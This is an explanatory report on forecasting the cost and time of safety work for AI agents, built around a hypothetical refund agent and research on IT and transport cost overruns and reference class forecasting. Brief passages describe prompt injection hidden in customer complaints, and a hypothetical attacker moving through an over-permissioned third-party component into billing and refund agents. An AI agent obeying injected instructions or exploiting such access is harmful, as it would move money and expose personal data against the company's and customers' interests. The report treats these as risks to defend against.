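# Forecasting the true cost and time of making AI agents safe to deploy

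## What must be done before an AI agent is safe to deploy, and how is the cost counted?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with limited human approval. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes answers, an agent can also search a database, change a record, send an e-mail or make a payment. A company that wants to use an agent has to pay for building it and for the safety work, which means keeping the agent's harmful actions acceptably rare in a stated use and showing that they are that rare.

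Managers have to estimate the cost and completion date of safety work before it starts, and cost estimates for large projects are usually too low. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) compares eleven studies of transport projects, in which the share of projects that went over budget ranged from 52% to 95%. It is harder to say whether safety work on agents overruns in the same way, because no public dataset compares its planned and actual costs. Any forecast therefore has to borrow from fields with longer records.

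In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, a company wants an agent to read customer e-mail and issue refunds. Its managers estimate that the build will cost $4 million and that the safety work before launch will cost $1 million and take six months.

### What "safe" means for an agent

The definition of an agent above is a working one. No consensus exists, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set entry conditions rather than choose a definition. To be included, an agent must plan towards a broad goal, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The refund agent would fail the last condition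 because it does only one job, but it still counts as an agent for safety purposes because it moves money without a person involved at every step.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the tolerable level depends on the context. So nobody can say whether an agent is safe until someone has stated what it will be used for and what rate of harm they will tolerate. The refund company might accept one undeserved refund in a thousand, but it would not accept a stranger's card details in one e-mail in a thousand. If it later lets the same agent close accounts, it has to decide again what rate of harm is tolerable.

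Engineers in older safety-critical fields also claim that a system is safe only for a specific use. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition, which limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". ISO/IEC require the company to include reasonably foreseeable misuse as part of that use. For the refund agent, that means customers who lie and attackers who hide instructions to the agent inside an ordinary-looking complaint (a prompt injection).

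A company could reasonably ask whether to build this agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Refunds involve money and personal data, so this agent falls outside that advice, and the company has to do more safety work to compensate for the added risk.

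### The safety work, task by task

No standard list of this work exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent industry that generally lacks standardised safety practices. This makes forecasting harder, because a team without a checklist can leave whole tasks out of its budget. But the guides from Singapore and from the six cyber agencies overlap a good deal, and seven tasks cover most of the work.

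**Limits on permissions.** The team gives the agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger of broad access with a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets. The company adds a scheduling component from another vendor and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on its old authorisations, and the attacker gets into the agents that handle billing and refunds.

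IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in the prompt, which a model can ignore. If the payment system rejects any refund above a cap, the cap holds whatever the model writes. Most of the cost of such limits comes once, at the design stage. But the attack on the ticket agent succeeded partly because nobody checked the agent's access again after start-up, so the company also has to pay for regular audits.

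**Training or configuring behaviour.** The developer of the underlying model trains it. The company that deploys the agent mostly writes instructions and step-by-step procedures, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on model families from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer's safety training does not fully carry over to agents, which are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are as chatbots, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The company pays for writing the instructions and procedures once per model, because a new model may respond differently to the old ones.

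**Safeguards and monitoring** include filters on the agent's inputs and outputs, human approval for some actions, and logs of everything the agent does. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should require human approval. Engineers build a filter once, but somebody has to approve refunds and read alerts for as long as the agent runs. Stability Solutions, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. It expects to drop this check when the agent becomes more reliable.

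Approvers also get tired and start to trust the machine, so IMDA wants companies to audit the approvals. A company that buys a ready-made platform still has to pay for safety work. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules that the customer must choose and configure.

A tester has to check the agent's final answer and the actions that led to it, including whether it called the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and asked for approval when it should have. The same input can produce different actions on different days, so each test has to run many times, and the rarer the harm, the more runs it takes to show that it is rare. Even a narrow test takes preparation. To find out whether one property company's agent leaked data between users, the consultancy Knovel Engineering set up seven user accounts to test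 against four areas of the business, and held long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden topics.

Tests also create more work, because a team that finds a problem has to fix it and test again. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. The procedure in ISO/IEC's guide is a similar loop, in which a team assesses the risk, reduces it if it is not tolerable, and assesses it again. This repetition is probably the hardest part of the cost to forecast, because a manager can price one round of testing fairly well but does not know how many rounds there will be. After launch, the company keeps paying for tests, but at a lower level.

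Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, argue that coding agents make this imbalance worse because code becomes cheap to produce while checking it still requires scarce human attention. They also argue that organisations underestimate the rework. The paper is theoretical and has no field data to support this argument. If they are right, the refund company's $4 million will shrink faster than its $1 million.

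**Outside review.** The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular third-party reviews, which makes review a recurring cost. It is unclear how many developers pay for them. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only 3 of their 30 agents and no information either way for 23. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents. They searched public material and wrote to the developers, so a firm that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same in their data as one that does not test. The refund company therefore cannot look up what testing its competitors did or what they paid for it.

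**Incident response.** The company needs a plan for stopping the agent, containing the damage and going back to an earlier version. It writes the plan once and rehearses it repeatedly. Incidents can happen at any time. In the index, 8 of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. Four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

**Repeating the work when the model changes** is a recurring cost. IMDA suggests a light review for a small change to the prompt, but possibly a full one for a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy. New tools and new regulations can also trigger a review. The model's supplier often decides when a new version arrives, but the deploying company has to pay for the repeated work. The refund company's estimate stops at launch day, so it doesn't include this cost.

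### Counting an overrun

The overrun ratio is actual cost or time divided by the estimate. A ratio of 1.0 means the project was on budget or on schedule, and 1.8 means it ran 80% over. Some researchers subtract one and report the result as a percentage, as in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019).

One ratio describes only one project, so a manager planning a new one needs the spread of ratios across many. Suppose ten finished projects each had a budget of $1 million, and their final costs, in millions, were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.0 (all invented). Five cost $1.2 million or less, so $1.2 million is the P50, the budget that 50% of comparable projects would have met. A manager who budgets at the P50 accepts an even chance of running over. Eight cost $1.8 million or less, so $1.8 million is the P80. The average is $1.62 million,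 well above the P50, because the most expensive projects pull it up. P50 and P80 completion dates are defined the same way.

The overrun ratio depends on which estimate the final cost is divided by. Suppose the refund company's safety work ends up costing $1.8 million. Someone promised it for $600,000 on the first slide, the board approved $1 million, and the contract with an outside security firm brought the expected total to $1.5 million. The overrun ratio is then 3.0, 1.8 or 1.2, depending on the baseline. Estimates generally improve as a project goes on, so a later baseline usually gives a smaller overrun.

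Real projects show the same effect. Cantarelli and colleagues measured 78 Dutch roads, railways, bridges and tunnels from the formal decision to build and found an average overrun of 16.5%. Costs rose by 19.7% on average before construction began, then came in 4.5% under during construction, so a researcher who started counting at construction would have concluded that the projects came in under budget. For roadworks in Hong Kong, *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) shows the bias shrinking as construction approaches, until the estimates were in effect P50s, as likely to be too high as too low.

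People with a stake in the result argue about which budget to measure overruns from. The managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, two Scandinavian sea crossings, objected to the overruns reported in *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013). They wanted to measure from a later budget that already included design changes politicians had approved, for example to protect the environment. An AI team could easily make the same case for safety requirements added halfway through a project.

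In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) answer a similar objection from two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who preferred to measure overruns from the contract. They reply that the baseline should depend on the question. The contract is the right baseline for judging a contractor, while the approved budget is the right one for judging whether the people who approved the project knew what they were agreeing to. The second question is the one that matters for agents, because a company decides whether to go ahead based on the approved budget. Anyone who mixes baselines should say so. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) compares NASA's overruns, measured from the final investment decision, with SpaceX's, measured from the contract award, and warns about comparing apples and oranges.

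Agents add two complications. Safety work on an agent continues until the company retires it, whereas a bridge's construction bill closes around the day it opens. The "actual cost" of an agent's safety work can therefore only be measured up to a chosen cut-off date, and the estimate has to use the same date. The distinction between build and safety work is also unclear. A cap on refunds could go in either budget, and moving it from one to the other changes the safety overrun but not the total cost.

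### The alignment tax

Researchers also describe the cost of safety as an alignment tax, which is the extra cost of an AI system that does what people intend, compared with an otherwise similar system that does not. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, splits this tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a variant of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation.
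- A development tax is the money and effort that go into alignment, such as the wages of the people who rate a model's answers during training.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. OpenAI's alignment training for GPT-3 took about nine months from start to finish.

Leike had model developers in mind. A company that rents a model pays part of the developer's tax through the price, and its own safety work adds to that. Under this broader definition, the refund company expects a development tax of $1 million on a $4 million build, or 25%. It also expects a time-to-deployment tax of up to six months, depending on how much of the safety work it can do during the build. Its estimate has no figure for the performance tax, but there will be one, because the agent can't finish a refund by itself when a human has to sign it.

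## How far do software projects overrun their estimates, and why?

About six in ten IT projects finish within budget, but some of the others overrun so badly that the average project costs 1.8 times its estimate. These figures come from thousands of ordinary projects, such as personnel and supply-chain systems. Among the fields with long records, IT is probably the closest to safety work on AI agents, since an agent is software.

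Psychologists began with much smaller projects. They asked people when they would finish their own work, and then waited to see when they did.

### Predictions about one's own work

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a journal article in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to predict that one's own project will go better than similar past projects did. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for it.

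Their explanation concerns the evidence planners use. A planner who takes the inside view forecasts from the details of the plan, such as the tasks, staff and foreseeable difficulties. Taking the outside view means setting most of those details aside and asking, in Kahneman and Tversky's words, "how long do such projects usually last?"

The inside view gives low estimates even when every part of the plan is reasonable. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going smoothly. A planner who expects any one step to go smoothly will usually be right, but all ten will go smoothly only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Many planners add a margin for delays, but Kahneman and Tversky thought such margins were rarely big enough, because people start from the smooth plan and adjust too little.

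The report offered little data on how large the error is, but Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were close to finishing an honours thesis. They asked each student for a best guess of the date they would hand it in, and for the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The best guesses averaged 33.9 days from the call, and the worst-case dates averaged 48.6 days. The students took 55.5 days on average, which is 1.6 times the best guess and 1.1 times the worst case. Fewer than a third finished by their best-guess date. The averages leave out four students who had still not handed in a thesis two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger.

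Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so an adviser who knew the usual error could have adjusted their predictions to get useful estimates.

To test whether students made optimistic predictions only to look efficient, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students to name tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. The students who were told this were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students predicted that schoolwork would take 5.8 days, and it took 10.7. They said they were 74% sure of finishing on time, but only 37% did. These completion times were self-reported, unlike the thesis dates.

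In a third experiment, students thought aloud while they made a prediction. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems. When asked, they could remember missing earlier predictions, but they blamed temporary and specific causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's. A student who blames a broken printer for being late sees no reason to expect to be late again.

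The fourth experiment tested whether recalling past work would stop students from underestimating how long they would take. They had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. The control group predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group first described how they had done on similar assignments, which made almost no difference (5.3 days predicted, 6.3 taken). A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and described how that could plausibly happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0.

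This removed the bias without making individual predictions more accurate. Predictions in the third group were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the control group, but the errors went in both directions. A manager with only one project could therefore still get a forecast that is badly wrong, even if the forecasting method is unbiased.

Groups usually set budgets, but working in a group doesn't seem to make estimates more realistic. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies in which Buehler and colleagues followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more optimistic than individuals. However, the participants were all students with small tasks and no budget to defend.

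*How to identify risky IT projects*, by the Norwegian software estimation researcher Magne Jørgensen, describes an experiment in which experienced developers estimated the work needed for the same system. One group read that the customer expected it to take 1,000 hours, and another that the customer expected 50. Both groups also read that the customer knew very little about the matter and that they should ignore the figure. The first group's estimates averaged 555 hours and the second group's 99, while developers who saw no figure averaged 456. None of the developers who saw a figure thought it had affected them much. The $600,000 on the first slide at the refund company from the previous section could lower every later estimate in the same way.

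Jørgensen also asked developers what they had meant by the estimates they had just given. Of those asked, 37% meant the effort needed if things went close to ideally, 27% meant the most likely effort, and 5% meant the median. Another 22% did not know or chose something else. Some of the apparent optimism may therefore be a misunderstanding, in which a manager records a developer's best case as a forecast.

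### What the records of finished projects show

Early surveys of IT overruns gave very different results. *Double Whammy* (2013), a review of them, mentions a group of ten studies that found cost overruns of about a third, and a survey in which a 7% overrun was a reasonable expectation for two out of three projects.

An average can also hide very large overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found a mean cost overrun of 27%. But one in six projects went over budget by 200% on average and took almost 70% longer than planned. Those projects alone would add 33 percentage points to the mean cost overrun, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

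In *Overspend?* (2012), Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found a similar pattern across 1,355 public-sector projects with an average initial budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun and finished 24% late. But 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the median overrun in that group was 130%.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger sample of 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 of them. The estimates come from the final business case, so the baseline is the approved budget rather than the contract. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The highest was 280, for a small software customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That project alone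 adds six percentage points to the mean overrun.

But when the researchers split the sample into three groups by estimated cost, the extreme overruns followed much the same distribution in each, so small jobs like this one do not explain the pattern.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by many of the same researchers, compares IT with 22 other types of project, using data on 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them IT. The figures here come from Percival's summary of the paper in the newsletter *Beyond the Status Quo*. About 41% of the IT projects went over budget, one of the lowest shares of any type, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games in the data. But 18% of the IT projects went over by more than 50%, and those projects averaged 453% over, which would turn a $1 million budget into a final cost of about $5.5 million. No other type had such a high average overrun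 among its projects that went more than 50% over budget.

| Source | IT projects | Typical cost overrun | Mean cost overrun | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 | not given | 27% | one in six, averaging 200% over |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 1,355 (public sector) | 0% | not given | 18%, with a median of 130% over |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 | 0% | 80% | 11% cost more than twice the estimate |
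| *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* | 5,360 | not given | not given | 18%, averaging 453% over |

The worst projects account for nearly all of the average overrun. The 18% of projects that overran by an average of 453% add 82 percentage points to the overall mean, which was 80% in the 2022 data. These figures come from two papers, but the samples are almost the same size and probably contain many of the same projects. If so, the other 82% of projects came in on budget on average. Jørgensen reports a less extreme pattern for software, with the worst 20% of projects causing 80% of all overruns.

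One research group produced all four datasets in the table, so they confirm one another less than datasets from four independent teams would. Only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers approached for the 2022 sample agreed to share data, and companies that keep good records may also run their projects better. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects. Jørgensen estimates that 10–20% of IT projects are never finished or bring the client little or no benefit. Both problems probably make the record look better than it should.

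### The mathematics of the tail

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Human height does not have one, because nobody is ten times as tall as the median person. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that IT costs do, and that above an overrun ratio of 2.0 they follow a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the density at a ratio x is

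0.65 × (x / 2.0)^−2.3

The density is the height of the curve at x, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. The formula fits 495 projects, about 11% of those with cost data. The power law fitted better than a lognormal distribution, which is skewed but has a thinner tail.

Statisticians give the exponent of a power law either for the density or for the tail, which is the share of projects beyond x. The 2022 result, 2.3, is a density exponent. The tail exponent is always one less, because summing the density from x upwards raises the power of x by one, here from −2.3 to −1.3. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is therefore (x / 2.0)^−1.3. About 41% of them cost more than four times the estimate, and 12% cost more than ten times.

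The mean is finite only if the tail exponent is above 1 (equivalently, a density exponent above 2). Here the tail exponent is 1.3, so the mean is finite, and the mean ratio within the tail is 1.3 × 2.0 / 0.3, or 8.7. If 11% of projects average 8.7 and the other 89% average about 1.0, the overall mean is 1.8, which matches the measured value.

According to Percival, the figure for IT in the 2025 paper, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, is 0.92. It should be compared with 1.3, because comparing it with 2.3 would exaggerate the difference between the tails. The paper's abstract calls its figure a "Pareto 1 tail parameter" and says that the mean is infinite at 1 or below, which is true only of the tail exponent.

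They still fall on opposite sides of 1, so the two papers seem to disagree about whether IT overruns have a finite mean. The 2022 data cannot settle this. Across resamples of the data, the density exponent averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so a value slightly below 2, which would make the mean infinite, is possible. The exponent also depends on where the tail is taken to begin, and it drops below 2 for starting points between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. The 2022 paper concludes from this range that the average overrun "does not exist", which goes too far, because whether a mean is finite depends on how the tail behaves all the way out. For higher starting points the exponent goes back above 2, although very few projects are left by then.

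Every real project has a finite cost, because the money runs out or someone cancels it. In practice, an infinite mean would show up as an average that never settles as more projects are added. With a tail exponent of 1.3, a sample ten times as large should contain a worst case about six times as bad. With an exponent of 0.92, the worst case should be about twelve times as bad, so it grows faster than the number of projects and keeps raising the average. The published averages rose from 27% with 1,471 projects to 80% with 4,677, though the samples also differ in other ways.

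Percentiles are much more stable. In the IT data, the P50 is 1.0 times the estimate, the P80 is a little under 1.5 and the P90 is about 2.1, whichever exponent is right. A budget based on these figures does not depend on how far the worst project overran.

Schedule overruns are less extreme than cost overruns. For 962 projects with schedule data, the 2022 paper gives a density exponent of 3.3, equivalent to a tail exponent of 2.3, which is well above 1. By that fit, about a quarter of the projects that ran more than 8% late took over twice as long as planned.

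### Are planners optimistic?

The median of 1.0 suggests that not all planners are optimists. If they were, most IT projects would go over budget, but 59% did not. By contrast, about 70% of the thesis students missed their own best guess, so results from students need some adjustment before they can apply to company budgets.

The median may make the estimates look more accurate than they were, however. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of all public-sector IT projects had lost an average of 75% of their budget in the preceding four years. A project that loses most of its budget can finish below its original estimate no matter how bad the estimate was, though it presumably delivers less. It is unclear how many such projects are in the 2022 data. Some estimates in that data also included a reserve of up to 15%, so a project could slightly exceed its expected cost and still count as on budget.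 The typical public-sector project had no cost overrun but was 24% late, so its managers had been too optimistic about time.

The data better support a narrower claim, that planners often get the typical cost about right but don't budget for large overruns. The companies and agencies in the 2022 sample usually presented their estimates as the most likely case. Adding a 15% reserve to such an estimate is far too little for the 18% of projects that run over by more than half.

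A planner can make this mistake without being optimistic. Jørgensen gives the example of a shopping trip that most likely costs 50, but costs 65 on average because a few trips are expensive. Anyone who budgets for 100 trips by adding up the most likely costs will set aside 5,000 and spend about 6,500. The same happens with software tasks. In one project Jørgensen describes, the developers overestimated most tasks, but the total estimate was still 15% too low because a few tasks ran far over their estimates.

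### Lies, low bids and projects that seem unique

Some estimates are deliberately low so that a project gets approval, a practice called strategic misrepresentation. *Double Whammy* attributes the state of IT projects to both "political intent" and chance. Strategic misrepresentation cannot explain the thesis students' low estimates, because they didn't need approval. It also fits the IT data poorly as a general explanation, because if managers routinely halved their estimates to get projects approved, the typical project would overrun, and in that data it does not.

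Lying probably explains some of the bad overruns. If politics makes people lie more, government projects should overrun more than private ones, but the 2022 data only partly fit that prediction. Government projects had a higher mean ratio (2.1, against 1.4 for private companies), but the medians were close (1.0 and 0.9), and the researchers found no significant difference between the tails of the two distributions. Lying could explain more of the overruns in transport, where about nine in ten road and rail projects go over budget, according to figures from Flyvbjerg and Budzier that Jørgensen reproduces.

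Choosing the lowest bid causes overruns even if every bidder is honest, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose five firms bid for a job that will cost $1 million, and their estimates are right on average but typically off by about 20% (made-up numbers). The lowest bid will average around $770,000, so a client who always picks it will see an average overrun ratio of about 1.3.

Jørgensen had 20 developers estimate the same five tasks and then complete them. The lower the estimate a client would have selected, the higher the risk of an overrun. In nearly 800,000 small online projects, choosing a provider who bid less than 25% of the average was associated with a 9% increase in failures among equally competent providers.

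The winner's curse should raise the typical overrun as well as the worst ones, so it cannot be the main cause of overruns when the median is 1.0. The 2022 data also use the client's own business case as the baseline, which is set before a contractor is chosen. The winner's curse matters more for work that a company puts out to tender, which could easily include outside security testing of an agent.

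People also ignore the record of other projects because they think their own is unlike any of them. Kahneman and Tversky suspected this in 1977, and Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tried to measure it in *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025). They asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed, on a scale from one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with an average of five more percentage points of cost overrun. Of the projects that scored ten, 37% went more than 75% over budget.

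The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 projects that scored seven or more. They found a similar project for each of the 59, in the same organisation or industry. One manager at a logistics company had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

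The article concludes that the belief in uniqueness causes the overruns, but its evidence does not establish this. It does not say whether managers gave their scores before or after they knew how the project was going. A manager whose project is already far over budget has a good reason to call it unique, just as the late students blamed one-off events.

A project can also be new to its team even though others in the industry have done it many times. Jørgensen lists work that differs substantially from what an organisation has done before as a sign of high risk, and on that view a score of ten may partly reflect real inexperience. Either way, the manager would have benefited from looking at other people's projects, and teams building their first AI agent will be especially tempted to skip that step.

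### Bias or honest error?

The harshest argument in this field is over whether psychology is the main cause of overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who wanted to measure overruns from the contract, called the research on bias "myths" and "fake news". In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the root cause is behavioural bias, and they reject explanations based on scope changes or complexity. They also argue that overruns are not random error, because estimates have been wrong in the same direction for a century.

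Part of this is a disagreement about what counts as a cause. Suppose a new regulation forces a team to rebuild half of a system. One side can say the regulation caused the overrun, while the other can say that regulations change all the time and a sensible budget would have allowed for it. Both descriptions are accurate, and we can't choose between them from the overrun ratio alone.

The IT data are some evidence against a simple version of the honest-error view, in which planners make mistakes and learn from them. In the 2022 sample, the size of overruns did not change significantly over 13 years, though it should have shrunk if planners were learning from experience.

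However, Flyvbjerg's own later work, a 2022 paper, attributes the tail to complexity: the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one forces changes in others, which force further changes. To show that this could happen, the researchers simulated a system with 300 components. About half had no connections, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25, and another had 75. In each run, one random component went over budget by a random amount, and the same overrun spread to every component connected to it. Over 5,000 runs, the largest total overruns roughly followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.5.

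The simulation is weak evidence because the researchers built much of the extremity into its assumptions. They allowed a single component to cost up to 280 times its budget, and they gave two components an enormous number of connections. Some component went wrong in every run, so every simulated project went over budget, whereas most real projects do not. The simulated power law also began at a ratio of about 29, far above the 2.0 in the real data. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects.

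*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* is similarly cautious about causes. It reviews four older explanations: IT is a young field, software is invisible, its goals are often vague, and the people affected resist it. The authors say their data neither prove nor rule out any of these. They suggest two more, custom-built systems and hasty decisions, and only the second is psychological.

Overruns most plausibly happen because connections between components can let one fault make a project very expensive, and planners don't budget for that possibility. They may leave it out because of bias, or because they have never seen it happen. If 11% of IT projects more than double in cost, an organisation that has finished ten IT projects has about a one in three chance of never having had one do so.

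## How does reference class forecasting correct an estimate, and does it work?

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate using the distribution of outcomes in a set of similar finished projects. An organisation that has never had a project double in cost can therefore still account for how often that happens to others. Governments use the method mainly for roads and railways, so most of the evidence comes from construction rather than from software or AI agents.

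*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this and still given a short estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

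### From past projects to a budget

The forecaster first chooses the class, a set of finished projects that resemble the new one and are numerous enough to show a pattern. The forecaster then works out the overrun ratio of each one, using the estimate made at the stage the new project has now reached. The organisation decides what chance of running over it can accept, and reads the matching uplift off the list of ratios:

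U(p) = Q(p) − 1

Here p is the chosen chance of staying within budget, and Q(p), the p-th quantile, is the overrun ratio that a share p of the projects did not exceed. The budget is the original estimate times 1 + U(p).

The ten invented projects in the first section had a P80 of 1.8 times their budget. The uplift at p = 0.8 is therefore 80%, and a new estimate of $3 million becomes a budget of $5.4 million.

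The right p depends on the harm done by each dollar the budget falls short (a) and by each dollar that sits idle (b). A standard result from inventory theory is that p should equal a / (a + b). If falling short is four times as bad as leaving money idle, p is 4/5 and the organisation should budget at the P80. Few organisations can quantify a and b, so most pick a round number for p.

The UK government adopted the method for large transport projects in the early 2000s. Its current uplifts come from *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) by Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's own. The rail class contains 355 projects from around the world. Half of them came in no more than 19% above the estimate in their full business case, the last of three approval stages, and 80% came in no more than 60% above it.

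Suppose a rail authority has a full business case for a line that it expects to cost £100 million. Its P50 budget is £119 million and its P80 budget is £160 million, so it has to set aside another £41 million to improve its chances from one in two to four in five. The £100 million must not already include a reserve, or the authority will count the same risk twice. At earlier stages the same £100 million estimate needs a larger uplift:

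| Approval stage | P50 budget | Mean | P80 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline case (first) | £119m | £156m | £221m |
| Outline case | £119m | £133m | £177m |
| Full business case (last) | £119m | £130m | £160m |

The P50 stays the same throughout planning, and only the tail shrinks. Oxford Global Projects suggest that planners of a typical project hardly revise their first figure, while a minority of projects change a lot in scope. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) checked this work for the government in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* and were less sure. In another set of British rail projects, they found the median overrun rose from 40% to 60% between the first two planning stages.

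The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) prescribes the means, which for rail are 56%, 33% and 30%. The department uses them to judge whether a line is worth building, and sets the budget with a separate analysis of the project's own risks. A mean suits the decision on whether to build, because a government that builds many lines pays roughly the average in the long run. Adding only 30% would not give a safe budget, since the P80 uplift at the same stage is twice as large.

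### Tests of the method

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 large transport projects that governments approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. The 39 British projects used reference class forecasting and went over budget by 5% on average. Park compared this with an earlier study for the UK Treasury, which found an average overrun of 38% in 50 large public projects from the previous two decades. The British planners had aimed for budgets with a 50% chance of being enough (P50), and 62% of their projects stayed within them.

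The other 68 projects were American, and their planners used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer adds up a project's costs thousands of times, drawing each cost at random from a range the planners consider plausible. They aimed for P70 budgets, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The planners' ranges were probably too narrow.

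The fall from 38% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. The Treasury study covered public projects in general, while 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which tend to overrun less. In the data from Oxford Global Projects, British roads cost 20% more than their base estimates on average. Some of the fall would therefore have appeared even if forecasting methods had not changed.

Park included the American projects partly to check whether estimates had improved everywhere as technology got better. But Park has no American figure from before 2003, so Park cannot compare how estimates changed in the two countries. Earlier research that Park cites found no significant difference between British and American projects, which helps a little. Even so, Park cannot separate the effect of the new method from that of any other reform Britain made around 2003.

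The sample also leaves out cancelled projects and those still under construction in 2019, and the most delayed projects are often the most expensive. A sample of completed projects cannot include High Speed 2, a British railway, for example. In 2026 the government was still comparing the cost of finishing its first phase with the cost of cancelling it, according to the Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 HS2 Phase 1 decision to continue delivery* (2026).

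A bigger budget also lowers the overrun ratio even if the project costs as much as before. Adding 31% to every budget would cut an average overrun from 38% to 5% (1.38 / 1.31 ≈ 1.05). The smaller overrun doesn't mean that projects became cheaper, but the forecast still succeeds because the people who approve the project see a realistic price.

Individual forecasts also remained imprecise. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and their overruns varied more than those of the American projects, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points compared with 27. Individual forecasts by the students who planned around their usual habits were imprecise too.

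More recent British figures are less encouraging. *Overspending on major projects*, a page by the campaign group Transport Action Network, quotes the road regulator's 2024 estimate that a set of national road schemes would cost 27% more than planned. Some of that increase is inflation, which Park had removed.

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on projects whose outcomes they already knew. They compared it with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which predicts the final cost from spending and progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. They tried four reference classes, from construction projects in general to very similar ones from the same company, and the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

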